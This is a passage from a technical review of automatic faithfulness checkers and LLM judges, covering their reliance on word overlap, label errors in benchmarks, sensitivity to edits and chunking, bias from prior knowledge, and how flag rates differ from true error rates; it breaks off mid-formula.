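*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) tested two checkers against existing human ratings of faithfulness for news summaries from 16 systems. FactCC is an entailment model trained on artificial errors, and DAE was trained on human annotations of single words and grammatical relations. The paper compared both with density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. Density can't separate a faithful summary from an unfaithful one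 that copies just as much, yet it matched the human ratings about as well as DAE did and better than FactCC.

| Checker | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

DAE's scores should correlate somewhat with density, because copied text is usually faithful. But if DAE's errors were unrelated to copying, that correlation should be only about 0.14, the product of DAE's correlation with the ratings (0.38) and density's correlation with the ratings (also 0.38). Noise in the ratings could raise the expected figure, but it would reach the observed 0.76 only if the ratings' correlation with the summaries' real faithfulness were as low as about 0.44. It is more likely that DAE scored summaries higher simply for copying.

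This matters when people use a checker to rank systems. Given two systems, DAE picked the more faithful one 80% of the time, and ranking them by density alone was correct 81% of the time. Durmus and colleagues then compared only systems that people had rated as highly faithful and that copied little. Density differs little among these systems, and DAE's accuracy fell to 38%, which is below chance. They also trained a checker with a penalty whenever the density of the text could be predicted from its internal representation. This checker ordered 59% of these pairs correctly, compared with 28% for a checker with the same base model and no penalty.

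In dialogue, automated scores showed similar links with length and with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. On one dataset, scores from a program that rates the quality of replies had a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings and 0.51 with reply length. Rating quality is a different task from checking support, but an entailment-based checker for replies that draw on Wikipedia had the same problem. Its scores had a correlation of 0.37 with human labels and 0.51 with density.

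### Easy and hard summaries

Ramprasad and Wallace ran a broader set of tests on six checkers: QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, GPT-4o-mini used as an LLM judge, and UniEval. UniEval uses a language model trained to answer a yes/no question about consistency.

The researchers began by training a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone. The features were the word pairs and names that a summary shares with its source, the similarity of their sentences, the proportion of new words and new sentences, and the ratio of the two lengths. They trained the network mainly on summaries by older systems, then applied it to newer benchmarks. They called a summary medium if the network's confidence was in the lowest fifth. They called the remaining summaries easy if the network classified them correctly and hard if it didn't.

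All six checkers had their highest AUC on the easy summaries. For QuestEval and SummaC-Conv, AUC fell sharply on the medium and hard summaries. For the other four, it fell less on the medium summaries, but they also did poorly on the hard ones. Ramprasad and Wallace conclude that current checkers are still limited when shallow cues are absent.

The hard summaries still contain these cues, but the cues point to the wrong answer. A hard summary is typically either a supported one in words the source doesn't use or an unsupported one that closely follows the source's wording. Overlap is real evidence of support, so even a checker that weighs it sensibly along with other evidence will do worse on examples chosen because overlap is misleading.

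Wrong labels are also concentrated among the hard summaries, because a network that correctly classifies a mislabelled summary is counted as mistaken. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had four language models check 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, including those in LLM-AggreFact. The researchers reviewed 344 items on which a model had disagreed with the human label and given a plausible reason. They judged 117 of these mislabelled and 159 ambiguous, or 6.7% and 9.1% of the whole set. Both percentages are minimums, because the researchers did not review items on which the models agreed with the label.

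A hypothetical calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 labels are wrong, that the network identifies the true answer 80% of the time, and that there is no medium group:

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Total | Score of a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (network agrees with the label) | 744 | 14 | 758 | 98% |
| Hard (network disagrees with the label) | 186 | 56 | 242 | 77% |

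Even a checker that never made a mistake would appear to lose 21 points on the hard summaries. The drop that Ramprasad and Wallace observed therefore doesn't directly measure how much of a checker's score comes from shallow cues. Differences between checkers are more informative because all six were scored against the same labels. Bad labels alone wouldn't explain why QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped so much more than the others on medium summaries.

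### Corrections and harmless edits

Comparing each summary with an edited version of itself avoids much of this problem. Ramprasad and Wallace took unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite summaries in eight ways that should not change their faithfulness, such as paraphrasing, shortening, reordering sentences and substituting synonyms. A good checker's score should rise after a correction and stay nearly constant after a harmless edit.

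Scores from QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did not meaningfully improve after summaries were corrected. The other checkers responded to corrections, but harmless edits also strongly affected scores from UniEval and AlignScore, as well as SummaC-Conv. For some checkers, a superficial change moved the score more than a real correction. GPT-4o-mini came closest to the ideal, as it gave corrected summaries higher scores and its scores changed little after most rewrites. It was weaker in a separate test where altered sources contradicted its prior knowledge.

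One of the eight edits added an irrelevant sentence from the source to an unfaithful summary. For all the checkers except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini, this raised the score disproportionately, often by as much as a correction did. Part of the rise may come from averaging sentence scores. If a summary's two sentences score 0.9 and 0.1, adding a copied sentence that scores 1.0 raises the mean from 0.50 to 0.67, even though the unsupported sentence remains.

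Ramprasad and Wallace also tried additions with no factual content. These raised several checkers' scores by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as real corrections did. The increase was often larger than the gap in scores between summaries from small and large language models. GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed. Averaging may contribute to the increases here too, but a sentence that states nothing about the source's subject shouldn't get a high score.

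All these figures are changes in scores, which may not change verdicts. At a threshold of 0.5, a summary whose score rises from 0.20 to 0.35 is still flagged, while one whose score rises from 0.45 to 0.60 now passes. When developers rank systems by average score, both rises count equally.

Negation caused errors even in checkers that handled other rewrites well. For example, one summary said that the author mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day, and the rewrite said that the author didn't realise the test was not on the day they thought. Edits like this often lowered the scores given by MiniCheck and UniEval and, to a lesser degree, those given by GPT-4o-mini.

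Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated most of these edits on summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers. They tested Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the larger MiniCheck model, but no LLM judge. MiniCheck's scores changed very little except after negation, especially in the legal summaries. AlignScore's scores fell sharply on legal text after paraphrasing, negation and shortening.

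MiniCheck's scores may have seemed stable partly because they were low to begin with, which left little room for them to fall. When it checked summaries against a few retrieved sentences at a time, its average scores for the unedited summaries were only 0.11 to 0.19 on the stories and 0.15 to 0.17 on the scientific papers, even though people had written those summaries. The averages were 0.47 to 0.60 on the court judgments, where the drop after negation was clearest.

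Some of the negated summaries also changed the meaning. In one example from Mujahid and colleagues, the original says that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the supposedly equivalent version says that they do not. A checker should give that version a lower score. Using an automatic check, the researchers found more contradictions in negated summaries than in other rewrites, which they regarded as expected. They did not have people verify the edits, so it is unclear how much of the drop in scores is the checkers' error. Ramprasad and Wallace checked a sample of their own edits by hand, and their example about the test date preserves the meaning, so the checkers' weakness is probably real but smaller than the scores suggest.

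### Close copies and distant paraphrases

To study overlap without editing any text, Godbole and Jia grouped the claims in LLM-AggreFact by ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's two-word sequences that also occur in the source. Suppose the source is "The library closed in March 2019 for roof repairs and reopened in June 2020". The false claim "The library reopened in March 2019" has a precision of 0.8, because four of its five two-word sequences are in the source. The true claim "The building was shut for over a year" scores zero because it shares none.

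Godbole and Jia tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three MiniCheck models. In summarization and long-form question answering, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared much of their wording with the source. They also wrongly flagged many supported claims that shared little wording with the source. Godbole and Jia conclude that word overlap may explain a significant part of the checkers' behaviour.

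The same results show that the checkers detect more than overlap. Claims within one group overlap with their sources to a similar degree, so a program that only counted shared words would pass supported and unsupported claims at almost the same rate. Its Youden's index would be close to zero. If a checker passes 90% of the supported claims and half of the unsupported ones in the group with the highest overlap, its index is 0.4. The checkers apparently still compare meanings but become more likely to pass a claim as overlap rises.

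Claims that differ in word overlap with the source may also differ in difficulty. An unsupported claim with high overlap may contain only one small error, and a supported claim in entirely new words may need several steps of inference. This could explain why paraphrasing had little effect on GPT-4o-mini's scores in one study while GPT-4-turbo rejected low-overlap claims in the other. A paraphrase written on request keeps the inference simple, but a naturally occurring claim may require more complex inference.

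People also miss some errors in claims that share many words with the source. For example, human annotators accepted the false statement about Barcelona's lead. But on HANS, where word overlap is complete, crowd workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they showed no general tendency to treat shared words as proof. Godbole and Jia didn't measure how human accuracy varies with overlap, and they acknowledge that wrong or ambiguous labels could affect their results.

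Seo and colleagues provide evidence that such errors matter in a sample from TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of summaries of media interviews. The sample started with 50 claims labelled unsupported, but only 31 unsupported claims remained after they corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous items. A perfect checker that passed the other 19 would have flagged 62% of the original 50. In Godbole and Jia's tests on the full validation data for the same set, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flagged 53% of the claims labelled unsupported and GPT-4-turbo flagged 41%. The samples differ, and Seo and colleagues rechecked only labels that language models had disputed, which favours the models. Even so, some of the checkers' apparent misses were probably not mistakes.

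### Claims that join distant passages

To isolate the effect of chunking, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B once on whole documents and once on chunks of about 500 tokens. Averaged over all the datasets, chunking lowered balanced accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but it made the checker flag more claims, both supported and unsupported. The checker wrongly flagged 20.5% of supported claims, up from 16.0%, and passed 27.7% of unsupported claims, down from 30.6%. On WiCE, which pairs Wikipedia sentences with the pages they cite, the share of supported claims wrongly flagged rose from 15.7% to 35.7%.

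They also devised a way to find the claims most at risk:

R2-diff = ROUGE-2 precision with the whole source − highest ROUGE-2 precision with any one chunk

Suppose one chunk contains "The town library on Mill Street opened in 1934" and another contains the sentence about the closure. The claim "The library opened in 1934 and closed in March 2019" has nine two-word sequences. The whole source contains six of them and the better-matching chunk contains four, so R2-diff is 2/9, or about 0.22. When R2-diff was above zero, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of claims on eight of eleven datasets. The opposite change always affected fewer than 5% of claims. Changes were less common when R2-diff was zero.

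The natural explanation is that no single chunk contains all the support for the claim. But a positive R2-diff also means that every chunk shares fewer words with the claim than the whole source does, so a checker that relied on word overlap would flag more of these claims even if a single chunk fully supported each one. Separating the two causes would require claims that one chunk fully supports but that share some of their wording with another chunk.

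Checkers can be more accurate when a long source is split at natural boundaries, such as those between articles or sections. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested checkers on eight sets of long documents. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B averaged 59.6% balanced accuracy with fixed-length chunks and 63.3% with chunks split at natural boundaries. GPT-4o reached 64.1% with the full source. All three scores are poor, since chance is 50%.

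Even when a checker can read the full source, its accuracy can depend on where the evidence appears. Wan and colleagues moved the documents most relevant to a summary to the beginning, middle or end of the input, and GPT-4o's accuracy changed by up to 7.8 points. The order of the documents does not affect whether they support the summary. The largest change was on a set of only 90 news summaries whose source articles had originally been in random order.

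### The families against the two conditions

The table compares the families of checkers on two of the conditions that a measure of support must meet. It covers models available up to early 2025.

| Checker | Ignores edits that keep the meaning | Reacts to edits that change the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering (QuestEval) | Partly: added source sentences had little effect | No: corrections brought no meaningful rise |
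| NLI (SummaC-Conv) | No: many rewrites moved the score | No: corrections brought no rise |
| Trained for the task (UniEval, AlignScore) | No: UniEval was weak on negation, AlignScore on legal text | Partly: scores rose after corrections, but harmless edits had comparable effects |
| Trained for the task (MiniCheck) | Mostly, except for negation and distant paraphrases | Partly: scores rose after corrections, but many high-overlap errors passed |
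| LLM judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4-turbo) | Mostly, with some trouble on negation and distant paraphrases | Mostly for corrections, but GPT-4-turbo passed many high-overlap errors |

Stability has no value on its own, since a program that gives every text the same score meets the first condition perfectly. QuestEval's insensitivity to added sentences is less impressive because it is also insensitive to corrections. The paired counting used with contrast sets would avoid rewarding stability alone. A checker would get a point only if it passed a supported claim and its paraphrase and also flagged a version with one changed fact.

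### Tasks where overlap predicts little, and tasks where it predicts a lot

A detector can do far more than match words when the task requires it. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) studied agents that fill in a tool's parameters, such as a flight date, without having the information. The conversation with the user is the source, and each value the agent enters works like a claim. If the user asks only for a flight to Sydney, any departure date the agent enters is unsupported, however plausible.

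Word matching is a weak guide to whether a value is supported. About 73% of the supported values appeared in the conversation, but so did 51% of the invented ones, since an agent can take a word from the conversation and put it in the wrong field. A simple matching program had an AUC of 0.670, compared with 0.966 for the researchers' detector. On tools from another dataset, the figures were 0.731 and 0.925.

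That detector reads the internal states of the model that produced the values, so it isn't a faithfulness checker in the usual sense. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also trained a more relevant comparison, a judge that learned from the same examples but saw only text. Its AUC was 0.915 on the familiar kind of task and 0.884 on the other dataset, still far above word matching. A text-only model can therefore learn to recognise support that shared words don't reveal. With a different agent model, though, both transferred poorly to the second dataset, where the detector's AUC fell to 0.649 and the judge's to 0.630.

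*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) compared automatic scores with the share of annotators who saw an error in short promotional descriptions of hotels. The correlation was 0.63 for word overlap, 0.67 for a recent NLI model and 0.08 for an older one. On text like this, a high correlation with human judgment is almost no evidence that a checker detects support, because counting shared words gives nearly the same result.

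### Newer judges, small edits and numbers

Most of the checkers in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025), which compared six kinds of hallucination metric, also found that judging with a language model, particularly GPT-4, worked best overall. Models that reason before answering might do better still, since they can look up each part of a claim in turn.

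Seo and colleagues tested several of these checkers. They scored them by macro F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the two verdicts, and gave the models no worked examples.

| Checker | Original labels | Corrected labels, ambiguous items removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 |
| The same model trained to reason | 70.8 | 82.9 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 72.7 | 85.4 |
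| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |

MiniCheck beat o1 on the original labels but trailed it by four points on the corrected ones. When o1 was given worked examples, much of its lead over MiniCheck came from datasets that require several steps of inference. Training Qwen to reason added less than two points. The corrections may favor language models in general, because the researchers found the bad labels by asking four language models to challenge them. They left those four out of the ranking, but other models may share their judgments.

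In the hotel study, Schmidtová and colleagues asked models to mark each error in the text. o3-mini, a reasoning model, missed most errors, although the few it marked were real. GPT-4o marked 556 passages, often for nonsensical reasons, while two groups of crowd workers marked 320 and 315. The human baseline was also poor, because only 24% of the workers passed simple attention checks and experts found no error in slightly over half of the workers' marks they reviewed.

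Tests from 2026 suggest that judges handle changed numbers fairly well. *C2-Faith* (2026) replaced one step in each of several correct chains of reasoning with a plausible but illogical version. Even when the new step differed from the old one only by a number or a mathematical operator, judges detected 81–100% of the errors, depending on the type of edit. If the judges relied on overlap, their accuracy would have followed surface similarity, but it didn't. These rates may not carry over to faithfulness checking, because recomputing a step in a calculation is easier than locating a claim in a long report.

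Language models still have difficulty with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested models on pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation that should change the answer. When a model answered the original prompt correctly, it changed its answer to the negated one in only 28.9–62.6% of cases. Both commercial and open models had this difficulty. The models were producing answers rather than judging claims, so the result doesn't show how well current judges handle negation, but it is a reason to test them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that could run such a test. It generates reversed versions of an answer, which should change a judge's verdict, and paraphrases, which should not.

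## When a checker judges truth instead of support

Supported claims tend to share words with their source and to be true. Language models learn many facts in training, so an LLM judge might pass a claim because it matches one of those facts, even if the source doesn't support it.

### Four combinations of truth and support

Suppose that one source correctly gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, and that someone has altered a copy of it to give Sydney. Two claims and two sources make four pairs:

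| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| True | "The capital is Canberra", with the accurate source | "The capital is Canberra", with the altered source |
| False | "The capital is Sydney", with the altered source | "The capital is Sydney", with the accurate source |

With the accurate source, a checker that judges support and one that judges truth both pass the Canberra claim and flag the Sydney claim. With the altered source, they disagree on both claims. So a test can show whether a checker judges support or truth only if it includes claims that are true but unsupported, or false but supported.

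False but supported claims are presumably rare in ordinary benchmarks, whose sources are mostly news reports, transcripts and reference pages. *DREAM* (2026), a method for evaluating research reports written by AI agents, had to construct some. Its developers took 15 true claims with supporting citations and wrote a plausible false version of each, with a citation that supported it. As they replaced more true claims with false ones, a score that compared claims only with their citations stayed the same. They present this as a weakness of the score, but a faithfulness checker should behave this way.

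True but unsupported claims are more common. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in machine-written news summaries. The source articles supported 67.7% of them. 15.5% were true but not in the article, such as the title "European Commission President" in a summary of an article that mentioned only "Mr Juncker". 14.8% were neither in the article nor verifiable elsewhere, and the remaining 1.9% misused something from the article.

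Even on these summaries, a program that judged only truth would reach a balanced accuracy of 76%, assuming all the supported items are true. It would pass every supported item and 441 of the 917 unsupported ones.

Benchmarks also disagree about how to label claims that are true but not supported by the source. *RAGTruth* (2024) labels them as hallucinations, but tags them so that users can treat them differently. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls an addition "benign" if world knowledge or common sense supports it and readers would accept it. When scoring detectors, it counts a summary with only benign additions as free of hallucination. Passing true but unsupported claims therefore lowers a judge's score on RAGTruth and raises it on FaithBench.

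Labels can also be wrong by a benchmark's own rules. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examined a re-annotation of RAGTruth that marked 3,540 additional passages as hallucinated. The paper attributed 286 of these to interference from prior knowledge.

A true claim that lacks support is worth flagging because it may be right only by luck. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tested models that could look up missing information before answering. The models couldn't tell from each prompt which of two situations they were in, and a guess that was right in one was wrong in the other. In 64 cases that needed evidence, the models gave 21 unsupported answers, ten wrong and eleven right by luck. A rule that checked only for support caught all 21. A perfect detector of false answers would have missed the eleven lucky guesses, even though the models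 had no better grounds for them than for the wrong answers.

### Attestation bias

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) coined the term "attestation bias" for a model's tendency to call a hypothesis entailed because the model's training text suggests that the hypothesis is true. They used Levy/Holt, a dataset of pairs of short sentences that relate the same two things in different ways. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas".

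To measure the bias, the researchers first asked each model whether the hypothesis, on its own, was true, false or unknown. They called it attested if the model answered "true". Then they replaced the relation in the premise with a random one, giving "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't entail that he is a politician. The hypothesis remained just as familiar, but the right answer was now almost always "not entailed". They compared two probabilities:

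ratio = p(model answers "entailed" | attested) / p(model answers "entailed" | not attested)

A model that judged only entailment would have a ratio of about 1. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. In a manual check, 9.6% of the random premises entailed the hypothesis by accident. If such accidents were equally common among attested and unattested hypotheses, they would have pulled the ratio towards 1 and so wouldn't explain the high ratios.

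McKenna and colleagues also replaced the names in both sentences, which doesn't change the right answer because it depends only on the relation. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailed pairs with their original names, 75.7% with labels such as "location X", 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. Some of the new sentences are odd, such as one about Helsinki exporting Granny Smith apples, which could explain part of the drop. But the sentences with rare names are no more natural than those with common names, and all three models did better on them. The researchers concluded that names help a model retrieve what it has memorised.

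The bias greatly reduced accuracy when judging by truth gave the wrong answer. For example, "Google owns YouTube" doesn't entail "Google bought YouTube", although both are true. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs whose label matched the truth of the hypothesis and 10.8 on the rest. These figures exaggerate the reliance on memory, just as the "hard" summaries exaggerated reliance on word overlap, because the researchers selected the second group for pairs where truth is misleading. The drop also varies by dataset. On pairs from the first PASCAL challenge, PaLM fell only from 87.1 to 83.4. The random-premise test is better evidence because it holds the correct answer constant.

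Attestation bias resembles the hypothesis-only cues in SNLI, since both let a model answer without using the premise. But the two have different origins, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*. A classifier learns from labelled examples that "sleeping" usually marks a contradiction in SNLI, and the cue is useless on data that people wrote differently. Attestation bias comes from pretraining, the general training on large amounts of text that comes before any specific task. LLaMA and PaLM, which had only been pretrained, showed the bias as strongly as GPT-3.5.

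Cleaning up an entailment dataset can remove wording that gives away the label, but it can't remove the facts a model learned in earlier training. Training on paired documents, as MiniCheck does but an LLM judge does not, offers some protection against both problems, because neither a claim's wording nor its truth can predict its label.

### The ConflictBank test

Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini for the same problem when it acts as a faithfulness judge. They used ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs each Wikipedia claim with a false variant and includes a document altered to agree with that variant. This let them build all four combinations in the Canberra table. For each document, they compared the judge's scores for the supported and unsupported claims.

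The gap between the two scores was significantly smaller when the document was altered (p < 0.001). The judge scored the unsupported claim higher in 0.2% of cases with the original documents and in about 3% with the altered ones.

That is a fifteenfold increase, but the effect is still small. With an altered document, a judge that scored claims only on whether they were true would have ranked them wrongly every time, while GPT-4o-mini ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. The source influenced the scores far more than the model's prior knowledge did. But this result covers only the order of the scores, and even when the order is right, a smaller gap between them can produce wrong verdicts at a fixed threshold.

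Prior knowledge may not account for the whole effect. If some altered documents still contained traces of the original fact, or stated the new one less clearly, the gap would shrink even for a judge with no knowledge of the subject. Invented facts would be a useful comparison, since a model can't have memorised them.

### Grading answers against a false reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Judging Against the Reference*, which tested thirteen LLM judges on a related task. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate agrees with the reference. The researchers replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and wrote a sentence-length candidate to match each reference. Of the four possible pairs, an ideal judge would accept the two that match and reject the other two.

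They made the replacements in two main ways. A random swap used the answer to another question of the same type, so Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became the actor Bing Russell. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as glaciers instead of volcanoes in a question about what Iceland is made of. The questions came from four datasets. These are some of the results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions:

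| Judge | Accuracy lost after the swap (points) | False answers that match the reference: accepted | True answers that contradict the reference: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.6 | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 94.4% | 74.6% |
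| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o rejected most answers after the swap, as though an answer had to be true as well as match the reference. A faithfulness checker that did this would flag supported claims. Qwen-2.5-72B instead accepted 77% of the true answers that contradicted the reference, which in a faithfulness checker would let unsupported claims through.

Most judges did worst on SciQ. Plausible swaps reduced performance much less than random ones. GPT-4o lost 27 to 49 points across the four datasets with random swaps and 8 to 22 with plausible ones. Lee and colleagues kept only references that all thirteen judges considered wrong, so both kinds of swap contradicted what the judges had learned. Much of the loss with random swaps must therefore have occurred because the answers were absurd, not just because they were false.

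The researchers checked whether the swap itself was confusing the judges by taking questions that a judge had answered wrongly and using its own answer as the new reference. The loss nearly vanished, and they concluded that judges can follow a swapped reference when it agrees with their knowledge, and that the earlier failures come from conflicts between the reference and that knowledge.

On these questions, though, the original reference is the one that contradicts the judge's answer, and the judges still followed it about as well as they followed the new one. Disagreement alone evidently doesn't make a judge ignore a reference. The reference probably has to contradict something the model has learned well. Judges in the study also lost more accuracy on facts that never change than on fast-changing ones, which supports this reading.

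Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to faithfulness checking. A reference answer is often a single name or number, and a judge could mistake an absurd one for a data error. An altered document provides a context in which the false claim makes sense. The question may also prompt the judge to recall the true answer, whereas a faithfulness checker is usually given no question.

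### Judges from 2026

GPT-5, the newest judge in that study, lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. Reasoning may partly explain this, since the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B also lost far less than the standard version.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, tested newer judges on a task closer to faithfulness checking. They converted little-known Czech and Slovak facts into short structured records, then made counterfactual copies by swapping names and fictional copies by inserting invented names. Nine language models wrote sentences from the records, and judges rated how faithful each text was to its record on a scale from 1 to 5.

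The researchers rated 648 of the texts themselves. The judge Kimi K3 gave higher scores than they did, by 0.35 points for factual records, 0.25 for fictional ones and 0.16 for counterfactual ones. The gap was therefore 0.19 points larger for texts based on real facts than for texts based on altered ones, about 5% of the scale.

Prior knowledge may not explain even this small difference. When the researchers asked Kimi K3 which texts were factual, it labelled 44% of the factual ones counterfactual. Its ratings exceeded the human ratings by 0.28 points on texts it had labelled counterfactual, but by only 0.05 on those it had labelled factual. If it gave higher ratings to claims it judged true, the excess should be larger on the texts it had labelled factual. But the facts were deliberately obscure, so the experiment can't show how Kimi K3 would treat a source that contradicts a well-known fact,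 such as which city is the capital of Australia.

The choice of judge also affected how faithful the writing models appeared. Kimi K3 scored texts from counterfactual records 0.05 points lower than those from factual records, while DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the same texts 0.18 points lower. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek, they would have concluded that the writing models were much less faithful to false information. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human ratings, and GPT-5.6 Sol came close, but the comparison covers only overall agreement. Kochelka and colleagues point out that a judge can agree well overall and still have this kind of bias.

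### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to use only the source. McKenna and colleagues found that an instruction to ignore prior knowledge changed little. Lee and colleagues had somewhat more success with GPT-4o, as the accuracy lost after a swap (in points) shows for two of their datasets:

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
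| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Judge only by the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reason step by step | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |

The explicit instruction removed about a third of the loss with random swaps but very little with plausible ones, which are more like the errors that occur in practice. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved results with plausible swaps but worsened them with random ones. The researchers read fifty cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. Prompting an ordinary model to reason evidently does not work as well as using a model trained to reason.

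A second remedy is to require a quotation. The judge's prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) forbids filling gaps with memorised knowledge and asks for an exact excerpt from a passage as evidence. An ordinary program can then check that the excerpt is in the source, which catches invented quotations. But the judge can still choose a real quotation that doesn't establish the claim. In the clinical answers Zhang and colleagues studied, 98.0% of Claude Opus 5's claims came with quotations that were in the text, but most of the claims still lacked full support. Those models were writing answers rather than judging them, so the study is only indirect evidence about judges. A required quotation makes a verdict easier for a person to check, whether or not it makes the verdict more accurate.

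Replacing names with type labels is meant to keep a model from relying on facts it has memorized. In McKenna and colleagues' experiment, this raised LLaMA's score on the pairs where truth was misleading from 8.1 to 34.4, and GPT-3.5's from 10.8 to 18.8. But both models did worse on the other pairs, and all three models tested became more sensitive to another cue, how common the wording of the premise is compared with that of the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues found almost no benefit for two later models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3. Both scored about zero on the misleading pairs with the original names. With type labels, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.5 and Llama 3 scored 2.4.

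Liu and colleagues did better by using the bias. Their method has the model generate about ten true premises with the same relation but different names, then averages its verdicts on the new pairs. To test whether "lions are fed on hay" entails "lions eat hay", it might replace lions with horses and cattle. If a true premise entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis is also true, so a model that judges truth will tend to answer correctly. Scores on the misleading pairs rose to 10.0 and 23.8. The method works for general relations between verbs, but it would be hard to apply to a particular fact, such as when a library reopened.

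Hiding names can also remove information that a judge needs. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) masked names in claims that a model judged without any source, and warns that some of the resulting drop could come from this missing information rather than from the model's failure to recall what it had memorized. In faithfulness checking, if the same label replaces a name in both the claim and the source, the source can restore much of what the mask removes, but not geography. If "city X" replaces Paris, no reader can tell that Algerians in city X are in France.

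The remaining option is to train judges on examples where the source contradicts common knowledge. Lee and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. The best evidence for it comes from entailment, where Elazar and colleagues made many models more sensitive to the premise by adding randomly swapped premises to their training data. Random premises are easy to spot, though. Changing one fact in a source, and training on both the old and the new claim, would do more to teach a model to check the source's details.

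### How much background knowledge to allow

One objection to all these remedies is that reading any source requires background knowledge. Telling a judge to use only the source doesn't specify which background knowledge it may use, and published instructions set different limits.

In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), annotators choose sentences from a document as evidence and may not assume even that London is in England unless those sentences state it. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates tests for LLM judges, tells the model to accept reasonable inferences and conclusions that combine several statements. A source that mentions a London hospital would fail to support a claim about an English hospital under the first rule and would probably support it under the second, so neither verdict shows that a checker has confused truth with support.

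A ban on all outside knowledge would stop a judge from using basic geography. A more useful rule would let it use the fact that Paris is in France, but not what it already knows about whether there are Algerians in France. Changing the source can show which of the two it relied on. If the judge passes "There are Algerians in France" with a source that says there are Algerians in Paris, it should flag the claim when Berlin replaces Paris in the source.

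In some cases, whether an added fact should pass is a matter of policy. A judge with background knowledge can identify "Mr Juncker" in an article as the president of the European Commission, but the title is still a fact that the writer added. Cao and colleagues argue that such additions can help readers understand a summary, but they should fail in a medical or legal product, where the reader may need to trace every statement to the document.

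## From single verdicts to error rates for answers and systems

Developers often combine a checker's verdicts into one figure, such as the share of a system's claims that the checker flagged. Readers may mistake this figure for the share of claims that are unsupported. The two can differ widely, even when the checker's accuracy stays the same.

### Reported and true rates

Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims and 100 of them are unsupported, so the true rate is 10%. Checker A has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.60. Checker B has a TPR of 0.98 and a TNR of 0.52. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.75 and a Youden's index J of 0.5.

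| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims flagged, of 900 | 90 | 18 |
| Unsupported claims flagged, of 100 | 60 | 52 |
| All claims flagged | 150 | 70 |
| Reported rate | 15% | 7% |

If u is the true share of unsupported claims and r is the share that the checker flags, then

r = u × TNR + (1 − u) × (1 − TPR) = (1 − TPR) + J × u

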